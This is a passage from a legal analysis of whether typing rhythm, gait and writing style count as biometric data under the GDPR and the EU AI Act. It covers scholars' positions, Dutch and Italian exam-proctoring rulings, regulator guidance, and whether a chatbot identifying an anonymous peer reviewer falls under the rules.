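Krausová also writes that only activity originating from a human being can produce biometric data, so a device's own activity doesn't count. If a reviewer gives a chatbot a few notes and submits the text it writes, the sentence rhythm is mostly the chatbot's. The reviewer's choice of objections may still be visible, but little else of their behaviour can be measured. This limit has become more important since she wrote, because AI-written reviews are now common enough for it to affect many cases.

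### Is a model's reading "specific technical processing"?

Under recital 15, the protection of people should be "technologically neutral", so that nobody can get round the law by changing technique. Krausová relies on this principle to argue that a biometric system does not need a special sensor, because a keyboard or mouse already turns behaviour into an electric signal. On this view, any electronic processing of data about behavioural characteristics can count as biometric, provided that someone uses the result to identify a person uniquely.

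A language model similarly converts the review into long lists of numbers and uses its weights to calculate an answer from them. When the answer is the reviewer's name, any part of those numbers that reflects his spelling and syntax has served the same purpose as the extracted features in a keystroke system. The numbers may exist only for a moment, but neither the definition nor the ban requires anyone to store the data.

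The opposing argument relies on the word "specific". The model does the same kind of calculation when it translates the review or corrects its grammar. If that counts as specific technical processing, so does summarising any e-mail, and the word "specific" adds nothing. Kindt thinks lawyers will probably understand the phrase as biometric processing, which suggests something closer to the pipeline that turned Ana's key presses into a template.

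Jasserand takes a position between these two. She notes that the definition doesn't explain the processing, except that its aim should be to identify an individual uniquely. On that reading, the scientist's question would make the processing specific, while the same model would be doing ordinary text processing if it corrected the same review. This is probably the most workable answer for general models, because it avoids treating every chatbot conversation as biometric. But it uses the purpose twice, first to decide whether the data are biometric and again to decide whether the ban applies. If only an identifying purpose can make processing specific, the numbers the shopping site uses to guess Ana's age band might never become biometric data, and the separate condition in Article 9 would add little.

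It is also unclear which data "result" from the model's reading. The model's temporary internal numbers are the closest match for a template, but the user never sees them, and nobody can say which of them reflect style. The user sees a name with a confidence figure, and it would be strange to call that biometric data, because biometric data are supposed to lead to a name.

Krausová argues that when a company tracks people's online behaviour to predict what they will buy, the resulting profile becomes equivalent to a biometric template once it can pick one person out of a group, even if the company never intended this. She holds that companies must therefore keep checking whether their profiles have reached that point. Her argument may extend to an AI model itself if it can recognise writers, since its developers did not set out to give it that ability either.

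The comparison works well for intention but less well for form. Krausová has in mind a profile that belongs to one user and that the company can find. She also rules out a profile in which a system has mixed several people's behaviour after mistaking them for one user. A model's weights mix the writing of millions of people, and no one can find a single reviewer's profile in them.

Even if a court accepted the comparison, the ban would not automatically cover training. Krausová applies Article 9 only when a controller uses the profile to distinguish a particular person from others. A company that sells a service for unmasking anonymous critics clearly does this, but a developer that trains a model to write and code may not.

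### Does a probable guess identify anyone?

Claude Fable 5.2 put its confidence in the wellbeing researcher's name at 27%, which looks too low for unique identification on Jasserand's reading. Ordinary personal data only have to relate to someone identifiable, but she argues that biometric data must relate to someone actually identified, and she adopts another scholar's description of unique identification as the "highest degree of identification". In a 2013 case about fingerprints in passports, the EU's Court of Justice held that fingerprints allow people to be identified "with precision". A 27% guess does not meet that description, though the Court was explaining why fingerprints are personal data and did not set a minimum for other traces.

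The law can't demand certain identification, because no biometric system provides it. Jasserand notes that nobody has scientifically shown that two people can't have the same fingerprints, and that every match rests on measurements and probabilities. PANELFIT's *Biometric data*, part of a set of guidelines on data protection, contrasts names and identification codes, which give a clear-cut answer, with biometric data, which give only a likely one. Searches of large databases produce false matches, but fingerprint databases still hold biometric data.

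So some level of probability below 100% must be enough, and the GDPR does not give a figure. Krausová argues that lawyers should not look for one when classifying a system, because an inaccurate system can still harm people and controllers could otherwise escape their duties by using bad technology. In her view, data become biometric when they enable a system to recognise a person among everyone enrolled in it, and whether the error rate is acceptable is a separate question. She cites research in which up to 87% of 3,800 internet users were identified by their behaviour, and up to 100% of a group of 55.

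General models don't fit that test neatly because they don't enrol people. The reviewer has to stand out from everyone in the model's training data, and nobody has counted how many people that is. A court would also have to choose what to measure.

If the definition were applied to each answer separately, the legal status of the processing would depend on whether the guess was right, because a wrong name identifies nobody. Under a strict version of Jasserand's view, a searcher who kept 250 names, 33 of them wrong, would have processed biometric data in 217 cases and not in the other 33, without knowing which were which.

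It could look at the model's general success rate instead, but that is much higher for ICML reviews than for Reddit comments.

The wording of Article 4(14) suggests that the test applies to each individual, since the data must identify "that natural person". Asking a model the same question about two comments in a thread could then involve biometric data if the writer is a regular, whom the model is likely to recognise, but not if the writer is a newcomer. This is odd, though the regular is also the one who needs the protection.

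The result would also change as models improve. Bulgakova accepts that behavioural data that identify no one today may do so later because they persist, because someone links them with other data, or because an AI system learns from them. This concession removes much of the practical difference between Bulgakova's position and Krausová's. If a writer has twenty years of posts online, those posts have already persisted and AI systems have already learned from them.

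### Kindt's objection

Kindt also objects that the law makes protection depend on what someone has done with the data and why, when the risk begins with collection. A company or government can gather an enormous database of faces or voices under the ordinary rules, as long as it doesn't process them biometrically. Police might search it years later, perhaps without telling anyone. She cites Clearview, a facial recognition company that built such a collection of images, as an example of the danger.

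She also finds the definition inconsistent with the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court. The court has repeatedly held that collecting and storing unique human characteristics interferes with private life. In *Gaughran v. The United Kingdom* (2020), it reached this conclusion about a man's DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph, and took into account what facial recognition could later extract from the photograph.

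Kindt's alternative would cover personal data that relate to unique or distinctive biological or behavioural characteristics and are "used or fit for use by automated means" to identify people or check who they are. She would also restrict storing such data in databases. The words "fit for use" replace much of the GDPR's use test with a capability test. The station's video would be biometric data from the start if it was clear enough for gait recognition, and so would the recording of the meeting.

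This works reasonably well for faces, fingerprints and voices, which are the cases she discusses, but it becomes very broad when applied to writing. If style is a distinctive behavioural characteristic and general models can identify people by it, then much ordinary text is fit for that use, including old e-mails, forum posts and student essays. A journal that keeps its reviewers' unsigned reports would have a biometric database as soon as a model could recognise the reviewers, even though the journal had done nothing new.

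## How European authorities have treated keystrokes and gait

A court could have adopted something like Kindt's test under existing law by holding that any record good enough to identify people is biometric. Students in Amsterdam came close to asking for that in a case about exam software, and they lost. The case is typical of how European authorities have handled typing and movement. In these cases, an employer, a bank, a university or the police recorded people for some purpose, and the outcome depended mostly on that purpose and on how intrusive the recording was.

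### Repeatable actions and soft recognition

*Avis 3/2012 sur l’évolution des technologies biométriques* (2012), an opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities, is the usual starting point. It defined biometric data as biological, physiological or behavioural features, or repeatable actions, that are unique to a person and measurable, even if the measurement involves some probability. It listed handwritten signature verification, keystroke analysis and gait analysis among behavioural techniques. The opinion was advisory and interpreted the 1995 Data Protection Directive, not the GDPR.

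Unlike most readers of the GDPR, the authorities described a photograph of a face or a recording of a voice as biometric information in raw form. On that view, the recording of the work meeting was biometric before anyone made a voiceprint. This wide definition had fairly little effect on controllers, because the Working Party thought that only some biometric data were sensitive under the directive, such as DNA that reveals an illness or ethnic origin. The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly but applies much stricter rules to them.

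The opinion also described newer systems that could collect bodily traits from a distance, while people were moving and without their cooperation, which matters for the man in the station. Some used "soft biometrics", common traits that cannot single anyone out but improve the results of another identification system. The man's height, for example, would not identify him, but it would shorten the list of people whose walk the software has to compare with his.

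The Working Party saw a shift from identification towards "soft recognition", which meant detecting people's behaviour or needs. It described a hypothetical shopping centre whose cameras recognise regular customers, follow their movements, tell a smile from an angry face and pick out possible car thieves before they touch a car. It called such systems biometric, although detecting anger does not identify anyone, and it wanted a proper legal basis and a strict check of necessity before they were used.

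The Article 29 Working Party's example for voice was software that analyses a caller's answers for stress and irregularities, to help financial companies find fraudulent claims. It considered the risks slightly different from those of identification, because such a system needs no enrolment and no long-term template, but it still worried that the software would flag honest callers as frauds. The GDPR's ban on biometric processing would probably not cover this use, since the company already knows who is calling and wants to know whether she is lying.

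### What people type and how they type it

The Working Party distinguishes traditional signature recognition, which compares the shape of the signature on paper, from dynamic signature recognition, which measures how the person signs, including the pressure, angle, speed and acceleration of the pen. A forger can photocopy the shape, but the movements are much harder to imitate.

Typing has the same two sides, the characters typed and the timing of the key presses. A keylogger, a program that records what someone types, can collect both. European authorities have dealt with the two under different bodies of law.

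In July 2017, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in a case about recording the characters an employee typed. A company had told its staff that it would log their use of its systems, then installed a program on a web developer's work computer that recorded every key press and regularly took screenshots. The developer admitted that he had programmed a computer game on the machine and done some work for his father's company, and his employer dismissed him. He sued, and the court held that the employer could not use the log as evidence. German law allowed secret monitoring of this kind only if concrete facts made the employer suspect a crime or another serious breach of duty, and this employer had no such facts when it installed the program.

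The court reached that result without treating the log as biometric data. A keylogger captures private messages, passwords and card numbers, so it intrudes deeply on privacy even if nobody measures how long each key is held down. The employer did not need typing rhythm to identify the developer because it already knew whose computer it was monitoring.

In December 2024 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 in a case involving an even cruder measurement. The company's software detected periods of 3 to 15 minutes in which an employee neither pressed a key nor moved the mouse, and the company could deduct pay for them. To do this, it only had to register keyboard and mouse activity, not what the employee typed or the typing rhythm. The CNIL found the monitoring disproportionate, partly because employees on the phone or in a meeting are working without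 touching the keyboard.

EU payment rules require banks to confirm many online payments with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the customer knows, something she has, or something she is, which lawyers call inherence. In a June 2019 opinion on what counts as each kind, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, accepted typing rhythm, or keystroke dynamics, as inherence, provided that the bank's method has a very low probability of accepting the wrong person. It also accepted the angle at which a customer holds her phone and patterns of body movement, which could include a walk recorded by a smartwatch.

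The EBA classified a memorised swiping path, the pattern some people draw to unlock a phone, as knowledge. A customer can teach her brother the pattern, but the way she moves her finger stays with her. The same distinction applies to Ana's log-in, because the colleague who learned her password did not have her typing rhythm.

The EBA's opinion is about fraud, so a bank can comply with it and still break data protection law if the GDPR's ban on biometric processing covers such checks and no exception applies.

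### Checking a claim and searching for a name

Legal scholars disagree about whether the ban covers verification, but regulators have largely concluded that it does. In its guidelines on police use of facial recognition, finalised in 2023, the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party in 2018, treats both authentication and identification as processing special category data. The ICO takes the same view in its guidance on biometric recognition. The Board was writing about faces, but its reasoning does not depend on anything specific to faces. Guidelines do not bind courts, so Bygrave and Tosoni may still be right. Until a court agrees with them, a bank that recognises customers by their typing should expect a regulator to ask which exception it relies on.

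Explicit consent may work for the bank if customers can easily choose another way of confirming a payment. Consent would be harder for Ana's employer to use, because an employee may not feel free to refuse. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, made this point about students in *Onderzoek online (video)bellen en online proctoring in het onderwijs*, its report on a 2020 inquiry into 12 colleges and universities. A student's consent is not free if she cannot sit the exam without giving it, and a university can't infer consent from her taking part.

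The difference between verifying and searching still matters once the ban applies, because a controller also has to show that the processing is proportionate. Searching for the author of the rude message would involve every colleague's template, though nearly all of them had nothing to do with it. The employer would need a much better reason for that search than for checking Ana's log-in, and a rude message is probably not enough.

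### Exam software in Amsterdam

The most detailed European material on keystrokes comes from the pandemic, when students took university exams at home and universities bought software to monitor them. After the Dutch government closed university buildings in March 2020, the University of Amsterdam chose Proctorio, a Chrome browser extension. According to the university's manual for students, Proctorio recorded each student's screen, webcam, sound and keystrokes. It looked for signs of cheating, such as looking away a lot, using a phone or "typing much more or less than fellow students". If it found an irregularity, a person assessed the recording.

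The central student council and others asked the district court to stop the university from monitoring exams with Proctorio, but the court refused in June 2020. *Nieuwe manier van tentamensurveillance* (Lodder and Westerdijk, 2020) defended the ruling, noting that the university processed no special data such as eye tracking, breathing or other biometric data. Proctorio alerted an invigilator only to significantly unusual behaviour, though invigilators could also look at samples of the recordings.

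*Court Decision on Remote Proctoring in the Netherlands*, a summary by ATP, an association of test publishers, reports that the court agreed with the university that the proctoring system, Proctorio, captured no biometric information. ATP attributes this finding partly to limits on who could see the videos and what they could use them for. That explanation is weak because restricting access to a video does not show whether software has measured anything in it. The better explanation is that nobody showed that Proctorio extracted features that could identify a student.

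The students appealed and lost again in June 2021. *Annotatie bij Hof Amsterdam 1 juni 2021* (Eskens, 2021) reproduces much of the judgment and comments on it. The students had argued that Proctorio might track their eyes and recognise their faces, and that the university was therefore collecting more than it needed. The judges replied that the automatic analysis was used only to find possible fraud and that a human check always followed. They found that the possibility of using the recordings for facial recognition did not prove that the university had gone beyond its purpose, and that the students had offered no concrete evidence that anyone was using them that way.

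The judges looked only at actual use and refused to apply a capability test. The university held video of hundreds of faces, quite possibly good enough for facial recognition, and Kindt's proposed definition would probably have covered it. The judges reasoned in the same way about the students' claim that the images revealed their race or religion. They held that the images were not special category data, since the university was not trying to learn these things and was unlikely to treat students differently because of them.

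The judgment did not settle whether the typing data were biometric. A count of how much a student types is almost certainly not biometric, because it cannot distinguish her from the many others who type about as much. If the record also contained the time of each key press, the university could have made a template from it. The judges' reasoning about faces would then apply to typing too, but the ban would not cover the record until someone made the template.

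Eskens agreed with the judges about the images and found the students' arguments about purpose weak, but she disagreed that online surveillance was comparable to supervision in an exam hall. An invigilator watches people in a general way, while the software continuously monitors a student's camera, microphone, screen, mouse and keyboard in a private room. The ruling also has limited reach because it was a provisional decision in summary proceedings and relied heavily on the closure of the buildings.

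Other rules applied even though the software fell outside the biometric category. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens declined to say in general whether proctoring was lawful and told universities to assess each case. It noted that European regulators use nine criteria to decide when a controller must carry out a formal impact assessment, and that meeting two is normally enough to require one. One criterion is judging people with an algorithm that analyses their behaviour, and another is the unequal relationship between a university and its students.

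Software that only checks whether there is a face in front of the camera can also harm people, by locking them out of an exam without identifying them. Ad Valvas, the news site of VU Amsterdam, reported on a student who had trouble getting into her exams because Proctorio did not recognise her face, which she attributed to her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that the university had not discriminated against her by using the software, but had discriminated against her in handling her complaint.

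### The Italian rulings

Italian authorities were stricter about similar software. According to EDRi's *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams* (2021), the Italian data protection authority fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 in September 2021. One reason was that the university had processed students' biometric data without a legal basis. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, the case began with a student's complaint.

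Bocconi used two programs from the American company Respondus, one of which stopped students from opening other programs during the exam. The other, Respondus Monitor, checked that the right person was taking the exam, according to the campaign group Reclaim Your Face. This is a form of verification, so the fine fits the regulators' view that the ban covers one-to-one checks as well as searches.

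Italy's Supreme Court, the Corte di Cassazione, went further in May 2024, in what appears to be the same dispute. According to its official summary, *Riservatezza* (2024), software processes biometric data if it films and analyses someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, highlights anomalous behaviour and reaches a conclusion. Taken literally, this could cover a program that only detects that a student keeps looking away.

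Such a broad reading is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's requirement of unique identification, since a glance to the left doesn't identify anyone. The ruling makes more sense if the judges had in mind a system that checks identity and behaviour together, as Respondus Monitor apparently did. If flagging unusual behaviour were enough, Proctorio's comparison of typing volumes would also come close to being biometric, lacking only the filming of the hands.

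The Dutch and Italian courts also had different tasks. The Amsterdam judges had to decide on thin evidence whether to grant an urgent ban, while the Corte di Cassazione stated a general principle about what counts as biometric processing. An Italian university would be unwise to rely on the Dutch result, and Dutch courts might still accept the Italian principle if students returned with proof of what the software measures.

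The Italian regulator has since advised universities to supervise remote exams through videoconferencing or platforms that do not collect irrelevant information such as candidates' location or biometric data, as reported in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Questions and Answers*.

In January 2026, the same regulator ruled on eCampus, an online university, after a report that it used facial recognition in a teacher-training course to identify participants and check that they attended throughout (Garante Privacy, 2026). eCampus allegedly asked participants for consent while telling them that they could not follow the course or qualify without giving it. Consent on those terms has the defect the Dutch regulator described. A university that replaced the camera with continuous typing analysis, to check that the same student was still at the keyboard, would have the same problem.

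Bocconi still uses Respondus, but its current checks for cheating include examining computer logs. Its exam privacy notice (Bocconi, 2025) lists logs from Respondus, the course platform Blackboard and the university's Wi-Fi network, which the university examines only to detect unauthorised use of AI tools, other software or websites. Such logs can show that a laptop contacted a chatbot during the exam, so they can provide evidence against a student without measuring her face, eyes or typing.

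### Movement on video

The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on video devices, finalised in January 2020, are the most useful guidance for the case of the man in the station. In them, the Board agrees with Kindt and with Bisztray and colleagues that footage alone is not biometric data, a move away from the Working Party's idea of raw biometric information.

The Board gave the example of a shop that shows customers different advertisements depending on their apparent age and gender. The ban does not apply if the system only sorts people into groups. If the shop wants to recognise a customer when she returns or enters another department, so that it can continue the same advertising, the Board considers that it is uniquely identifying her. The shop does not need to know her name, which fits Jasserand's view of identification.

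In the station, the ban covers software that uses the man's stride to find him again on the next camera, but not software that counts people leaving a platform or sorts them into fast and slow walkers.

France made a similar distinction in a law of May 2023, passed in preparation for the Paris Olympics. The law let the police and some transport operators experiment, initially until 31 March 2025, with software that analyses camera and drone images in real time at sports, leisure and cultural events. The software could alert an operator to particular events but could not take decisions. The law prohibited biometric identification, any processing of biometric data and facial recognition, and barred operators from automatically linking the results to other databases.

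A government decree listed eight events that the software could look for, including an abandoned object, a person on the ground after a fall, someone walking against the flow, someone entering a forbidden area, and a crowd that is too dense or moving abnormally.

Software that detects falls may have to locate a person in the image and track the position of their body from frame to frame. Gait recognition can use much the same measurements, so the French rule permits movement analysis unless someone uses it to tell one person from another. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, objected that software which singles people out by their posture or behaviour processes biometric data, whatever the law calls it. The Corte di Cassazione reasons similarly, treating the analysis of behaviour as biometric once it picks out something abnormal.

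The better reading of the GDPR favours the French legislators, since the software doesn't need any information that would distinguish the man from anyone else who falls over. But the group has a point about the practical risk. Both kinds of analysis use the same cameras and may share the first stages of processing, and travellers can't see which one is running. Changing the software would be enough to turn a fall detector into a system that recognises people, the kind of later use that worries Kindt.

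### From keyboards to texts

These distinctions work well for a keyboard because the characters and their timing are separate data, so a company can keep one and delete the other. The unsigned peer review is plain text with no timing data, so under the approach in the German and banking cases it would be treated only as content. It would deserve protection as something a person wrote, like the developer's messages, but biometric rules would not apply to it.

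A program that analyses sentence length, punctuation or spelling measures how someone writes from the text alone. Older European lists of behavioural techniques give some support to calling this behavioural. The Article 29 Working Party included handwritten signature checks, which traditionally examine only the finished mark on the paper. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, included game strategy, which, like a writer's wording, consists of choices rather than movements. It did so because a statistical model of how someone plays can expose an impostor using their account.

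A university that suspects a student of handing in someone else's essay could check in three ways. It could run a program that looks for signs of AI-written text, which would detect an event, like Bocconi's search for traffic to a chatbot. It could compare the essay with her earlier ones to check that she wrote it, which would be verification. Or it could ask a general model to name the author, which would be a search among everyone the model can recognise. If writing style counts as a behavioural characteristic, then under the regulators' position on verification, even comparing the essay with her earlier ones needs an exception from the ban. Many lecturers make the same comparison from memory when a weak student hands in a very good essay.

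## The AI Act's definition and where it stops

A university that compares an essay with a student's earlier work may be processing biometric data under the GDPR, if writing style counts as a behavioural characteristic. It probably isn't doing so under the AI Act, even though the Act defines biometric data more broadly.

### A definition without identification

Article 3(34) of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, repeats the GDPR's definition of biometric data almost word for word, but leaves out the requirement that the data "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person.

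The reason appears in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May. The Act also regulates systems that use biometric data without identifying anyone, such as software that guesses a caller's mood from her voice. If the Act used the GDPR's wording, its rules on such software would apply only when the voice data were also good enough to single her out.

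The omission matters most for data too weak to identify anyone. Suppose the shopping site that reduces Ana's typing to 24 medians rounds them so coarsely that thousands of customers share the same values. The rounded numbers can no longer identify her, so they are not biometric data under the GDPR, but they can be under the AI Act. The same is true of a grainy station video from which software can measure the man's stride but not recognise him.

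For the unsigned review, the omission removes the GDPR dispute over whether a 27% guess amounts to unique identification. The other two disputes remain because the Act keeps the words "specific technical processing" and "behavioural characteristics".

Recital 14 says the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's definition. This probably applies only to the words the two laws share and doesn't restore the ones that legislators dropped, because the text on the European Commission's *Recital 14* page also mentions categorising people and recognising their emotions as uses of biometric data. The Commission also notes that the GDPR's own definition still governs data protection, so the same numbers can be biometric data under the AI Act and ordinary personal data under the GDPR.

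### Key presses and words

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that behavioural biometrics monitor the "movements, gestures, and motor-skills" of people performing a task. Examples include signatures, gait, voice, keystrokes, eye tracking and heartbeats. The 2026 draft adds click patterns. The Commission more likely means how someone clicks than which pages they open, because the same passage refers to repeated motions and their rhythm or pressure. The addition therefore probably doesn't support Krausová's view that browsing habits are biometric.

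Both documents distinguish how a person types from the text they produce. In 2025 the Commission wrote that software inferring emotions from keystrokes uses biometric data, but software inferring them from written text, to define the style or tone of an article, does not. The 2026 draft changed "written" to "typed" and listed stylometry, the usual method for attributing texts to authors, alongside content and sentiment analysis.

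This example is about emotion, so applying it to authorship is an inference. One reason to accept the inference is that the Act's definition of biometric data does not depend on purpose. If the words of an article are not biometric data when a program analyses them for anger, it is hard to see how they become biometric data when a program analyses them to identify the author. The Commission also excludes social media activity from biometric categorisation, and much of that activity is text that people write about themselves.

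A lawyer for the reviewer could reply that the software in the example describes an article, while attribution concerns the person who wrote it. She could add that Article 3(35), which defines biometric identification, refers to "psychological" as well as behavioural features, and that someone's habitual choice of words might be a psychological feature. But identification still requires a comparison of biometric data, and the definition of biometric data does not mention psychological characteristics. The first argument is better, but the Commission's whole account of behaviour concerns bodily movement, and I expect it to treat authorship as it treats emotion.

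This distinction produces odd results when the typing rhythm and the wording come from the same message. Say a fraudster types "I'm abroad, please send the deposit first" into the chat window of an online marketplace that records the timing of key presses. If the marketplace matches his rhythm with templates from earlier frauds, it is doing what the Commission describes as remote biometric identification. If it gives the sentence to a general model and asks who wrote it, it is processing text. In both cases it is trying to identify the same person.

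The better method depends on the person. A fraudster has probably published little under his own name, so a model would be unlikely to recognise him from a sentence, and the timing of his keystrokes would be more useful. The peer reviewer is identifiable from his writing, and nobody has his key timings. The Act's biometric rules therefore protect the fraudster from the method most likely to find him but do not protect the reviewer from being recognised by his writing.

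The same distinction applies to speech. The Commission counts call-centre software that judges customers' anger by tone, pitch and volume as emotion recognition. Software that detects the same anger in a transcript presumably falls outside the definition, because it analyses only the words.

This line has a reasonable defence. Without it, spell-checkers and spam filters might count as processing biometric data, because they also analyse how people write. People can also control their choice of words more easily than how long they hold down a key. This second argument is weaker for the reviewer's slightly foreign syntax, which he probably could not have removed without help.

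### Identification and verification

Article 3(35) defines biometric identification as automatically recognising human features to establish a person's identity by comparing their biometric data with the data of individuals in a database. The identity need not be a name. Under the Commission's draft, police have identified an unknown suspect even if they learn only that the suspect already has a profile in their records.

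The high-risk category is narrower and covers only *remote* biometric identification systems. Article 3(41) defines these as systems whose purpose is to identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Passengers are actively involved if they walk up to a sensor to open a metro gate, but not if a ceiling camera films them, even if a sign tells them about it. According to recital 15, as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, consent does not affect whether a search counts as identification.

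Verification is outside the high-risk category if it is the system's sole purpose. Ana's log-in is an example, and the Commission's examples include bank log-ins and identity checks for online exams. By contrast, regulators treat verification as processing special category data under the GDPR. A bank that recognises customers by their typing could therefore have no high-risk duties under the AI Act but still need an exception from the GDPR's ban.

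The exemption also covers some one-to-many searches. A camera at the entrance to a power plant may compare a worker's face with the faces of everyone allowed in. The Commission does not regard this as remote identification because the worker presents herself at the door to gain access. Passport gates normally only verify a traveller's identity, but the Commission warns that a gate that also checks the traveller's face against a criminal database becomes a remote biometric identification system.

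The same could happen at Ana's desk. Continuously checking her typing against her own template would be verification as long as it only confirms that she is using her account. If the system detects an unfamiliar rhythm and then searches every colleague's template to find out who is typing, it identifies someone who has not agreed to take part. The search for the author of the rude message is also remote identification, although the author was sitting at the company's own keyboard.

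The draft's clearest gait example is a system that compares a fugitive's stored gait profile with footage from transport hubs. Following someone by the colour of his clothes and the outline of his body falls outside the definition, because the software extracts no biometric features.

The man in the station falls between these examples if no one has a profile of him and software only uses his stride to find him again on the next camera. In one passage of the draft, the Commission says that a template made from a single picture or recording of a suspect could serve as the reference database when police search other footage for him. But in another, it says that comparing faces within a closed set of crime-scene footage is not remote identification, since police match nobody against an outside database. The second passage is about working out what happened at a scene, while an operator tracking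 one particular man is closer to the first. The first camera's recording would therefore probably be enough to count as a reference database.

### Categories and emotions

The definition of biometric categorisation in Article 3(40) of the Act excludes features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. A filter that lets a shopper see a pair of glasses on her face may be excluded.

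Most biometric categorisation is neither banned nor high-risk. The shopping site that guesses Ana's age band from her typing rhythm is categorising her biometrically, but age is not one of the sensitive characteristics listed in Article 9 of the GDPR. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about a site that guesses customers' gender from their keystrokes to personalise advertising. Categorisation becomes high-risk when the system infers a sensitive characteristic, as when software sorts patients by stage of disease according to how they walk.

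The Act goes further for some sensitive characteristics. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorise individuals from biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Systems that infer ethnic origin, health or genetic data remain in the high-risk category. The Commission treats a system that claims to deduce race from a voice as banned, and one that infers airport passengers' ethnic origin from gait or face as high-risk. This boundary is awkward because a developer may find it difficult to tell whether its software infers race or ethnic origin.

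Article 5(1)(g) covers inferences about political opinions only when they are drawn from biometric data. The Commission's example of a prohibited practice is a social media platform that infers users' politics from biometric data in their photos in order to send them political messages. The article would not apply if the platform used their written posts, which would be much better evidence of their politics. The GDPR would still apply, since it restricts the processing of data that reveal political opinions, whatever their source.

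Article 3(39) defines emotion recognition as inferring someone's emotions *or intentions* from their biometric data. Physical states such as pain and tiredness don't count, so a system that warns a driver who is falling asleep is not emotion recognition. Detecting a smile doesn't count either, unless the system infers that the person is happy.

Article 5(1)(f) bans inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Ana's employer may not use her typing rhythm to tell whether she is angry. A university may use eye tracking in an online exam to see whether a student is looking at forbidden notes, but not to detect anxiety. Exam software like that in the Amsterdam case is more likely to come under a separate high-risk entry for systems that monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests. That entry does not require the system to use biometric data.

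The Commission reads Article 5(1)(f) as banning emotion inference only when it is based on biometric data, which keeps the ban consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. But the article itself does not mention biometric data. It prohibits the use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions. Legislators had defined "emotion recognition system" and did not use the term here, so a court could conclude that they meant something wider. In that case, an employer that has a language model search staff e-mails for signs of resentment would be breaking the law. This is the only one of the Act's biometric provisions that might apply to what someone writes without any argument about stylometry.

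### Banned, high-risk or outside

The strictest rule on identification is Article 5(1)(h), which bans police and others acting for law enforcement from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. It has three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. These exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing them.

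The ban covers use, not sale. It is limited to publicly accessible spaces, which the Act defines as physical places, so it does not apply to police who look for a typing rhythm on a website. Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect must request authorisation from a judge or a similar authority no later than 48 hours after they start. They do not need authorisation for the first attempt to identify an unknown suspect.

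High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. Most of these categories depend on the purpose the provider intends, which is complicated to apply to general-purpose models. A provider can also argue that a system within a listed use is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The provider must document that assessment and register the system, and it cannot make this argument if the system profiles people.

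| What someone does | Treatment under the biometric rules |
|---|---|
| Checks Ana's typing rhythm when she logs in | Exempt as verification |
| Searches all employees' typing templates for the author of a rude message | High-risk |
| Guesses a shopper's age from typing rhythm | Categorisation, but not high-risk |
| Infers an employee's anger from typing rhythm | Banned |
| Recognises a suspect's gait on live station cameras, for the police | Banned, with exceptions |
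| Recognises a passenger's gait on station cameras, for a shop's advertising | High-risk |
| Searches a voiceprint database for the unnamed speaker at the meeting | High-risk |
| Infers the speaker's religion from the sound of her voice | Banned |
| Asks a chatbot who wrote the unsigned review | Outside the rules, on the Commission's reading |

A use listed below "banned" is not necessarily lawful overall. For example, the shop that recognises a returning passenger by his walk would still need an exception to the GDPR's ban.

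### Does a model's memory count as a reference database?

The last row of the table depends on the view that text is not biometric data. Even if a court disagreed, the scientist's chatbot could still fall outside the rules on identification, because those rules require a comparison with a reference database and the model names the reviewer from memory.

The same point applies to general models that accept sound and video. If one of them recognised the unnamed speaker from audio of the meeting because its training data included her lectures, it would have done so without a voiceprint or a list of candidates. Voice is biometric data on any reading, so whether the Act's definition covered the model would depend on the reference database requirement.

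*Recital 17*, on the European Commission's website, supports treating the weights as a database. The legislators wanted a functional definition of remote identification, "irrespectively of the particular technology, processes or types of biometric data used", and a model that names someone is functionally searching among everybody it can recognise. The Commission also interprets "database" broadly. A database may hold data on a single person, and in guidance on facial recognition the Commission accepts that it may be temporary or decentralised.

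The draft goes further in an example about investigators using a reverse image search to find a terrorist living undercover. There the Commission says that the reference database can be "a transformation of biometric template(s)" from information on the internet in general. Training a model on recordings from the internet also transforms them into something that can recognise people, although no one makes a template of any particular speaker. The experiment with imitated Reddit users suggests that such a model can still work like a template.

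The Commission's 2025 guidelines count against treating a model's weights as a database, because they describe a database as a collection "specially organized for rapid search and retrieval by a computer". Developers organise weights to predict text or sound, and nobody can look a person up in them. The draft also requires the system to compare a sample with all the data records that contain biometric references. A model has no such records and does not compare a sample with each person in turn.

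Recital 17 also gives limited support for a broader reading of the definition. It calls for a functional definition, but the same sentence mentions comparison with a reference database, so technological neutrality seems to apply only to how a system makes that comparison. Article 3(35) similarly refers to data of individuals "stored in a database". A court could not drop the database condition without rewriting the definition.

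The second side has the better case on the present wording, but the result is hard to justify by the purpose of the rules. The Commission gives the feeling of surveillance and its effect on free expression as reasons for treating remote identification as high-risk, and neither depends on where the system stores information about people. A speaker at a protest has as much to fear from a model that recognises her voice using information stored in the model itself as from one that looks it up in a file.

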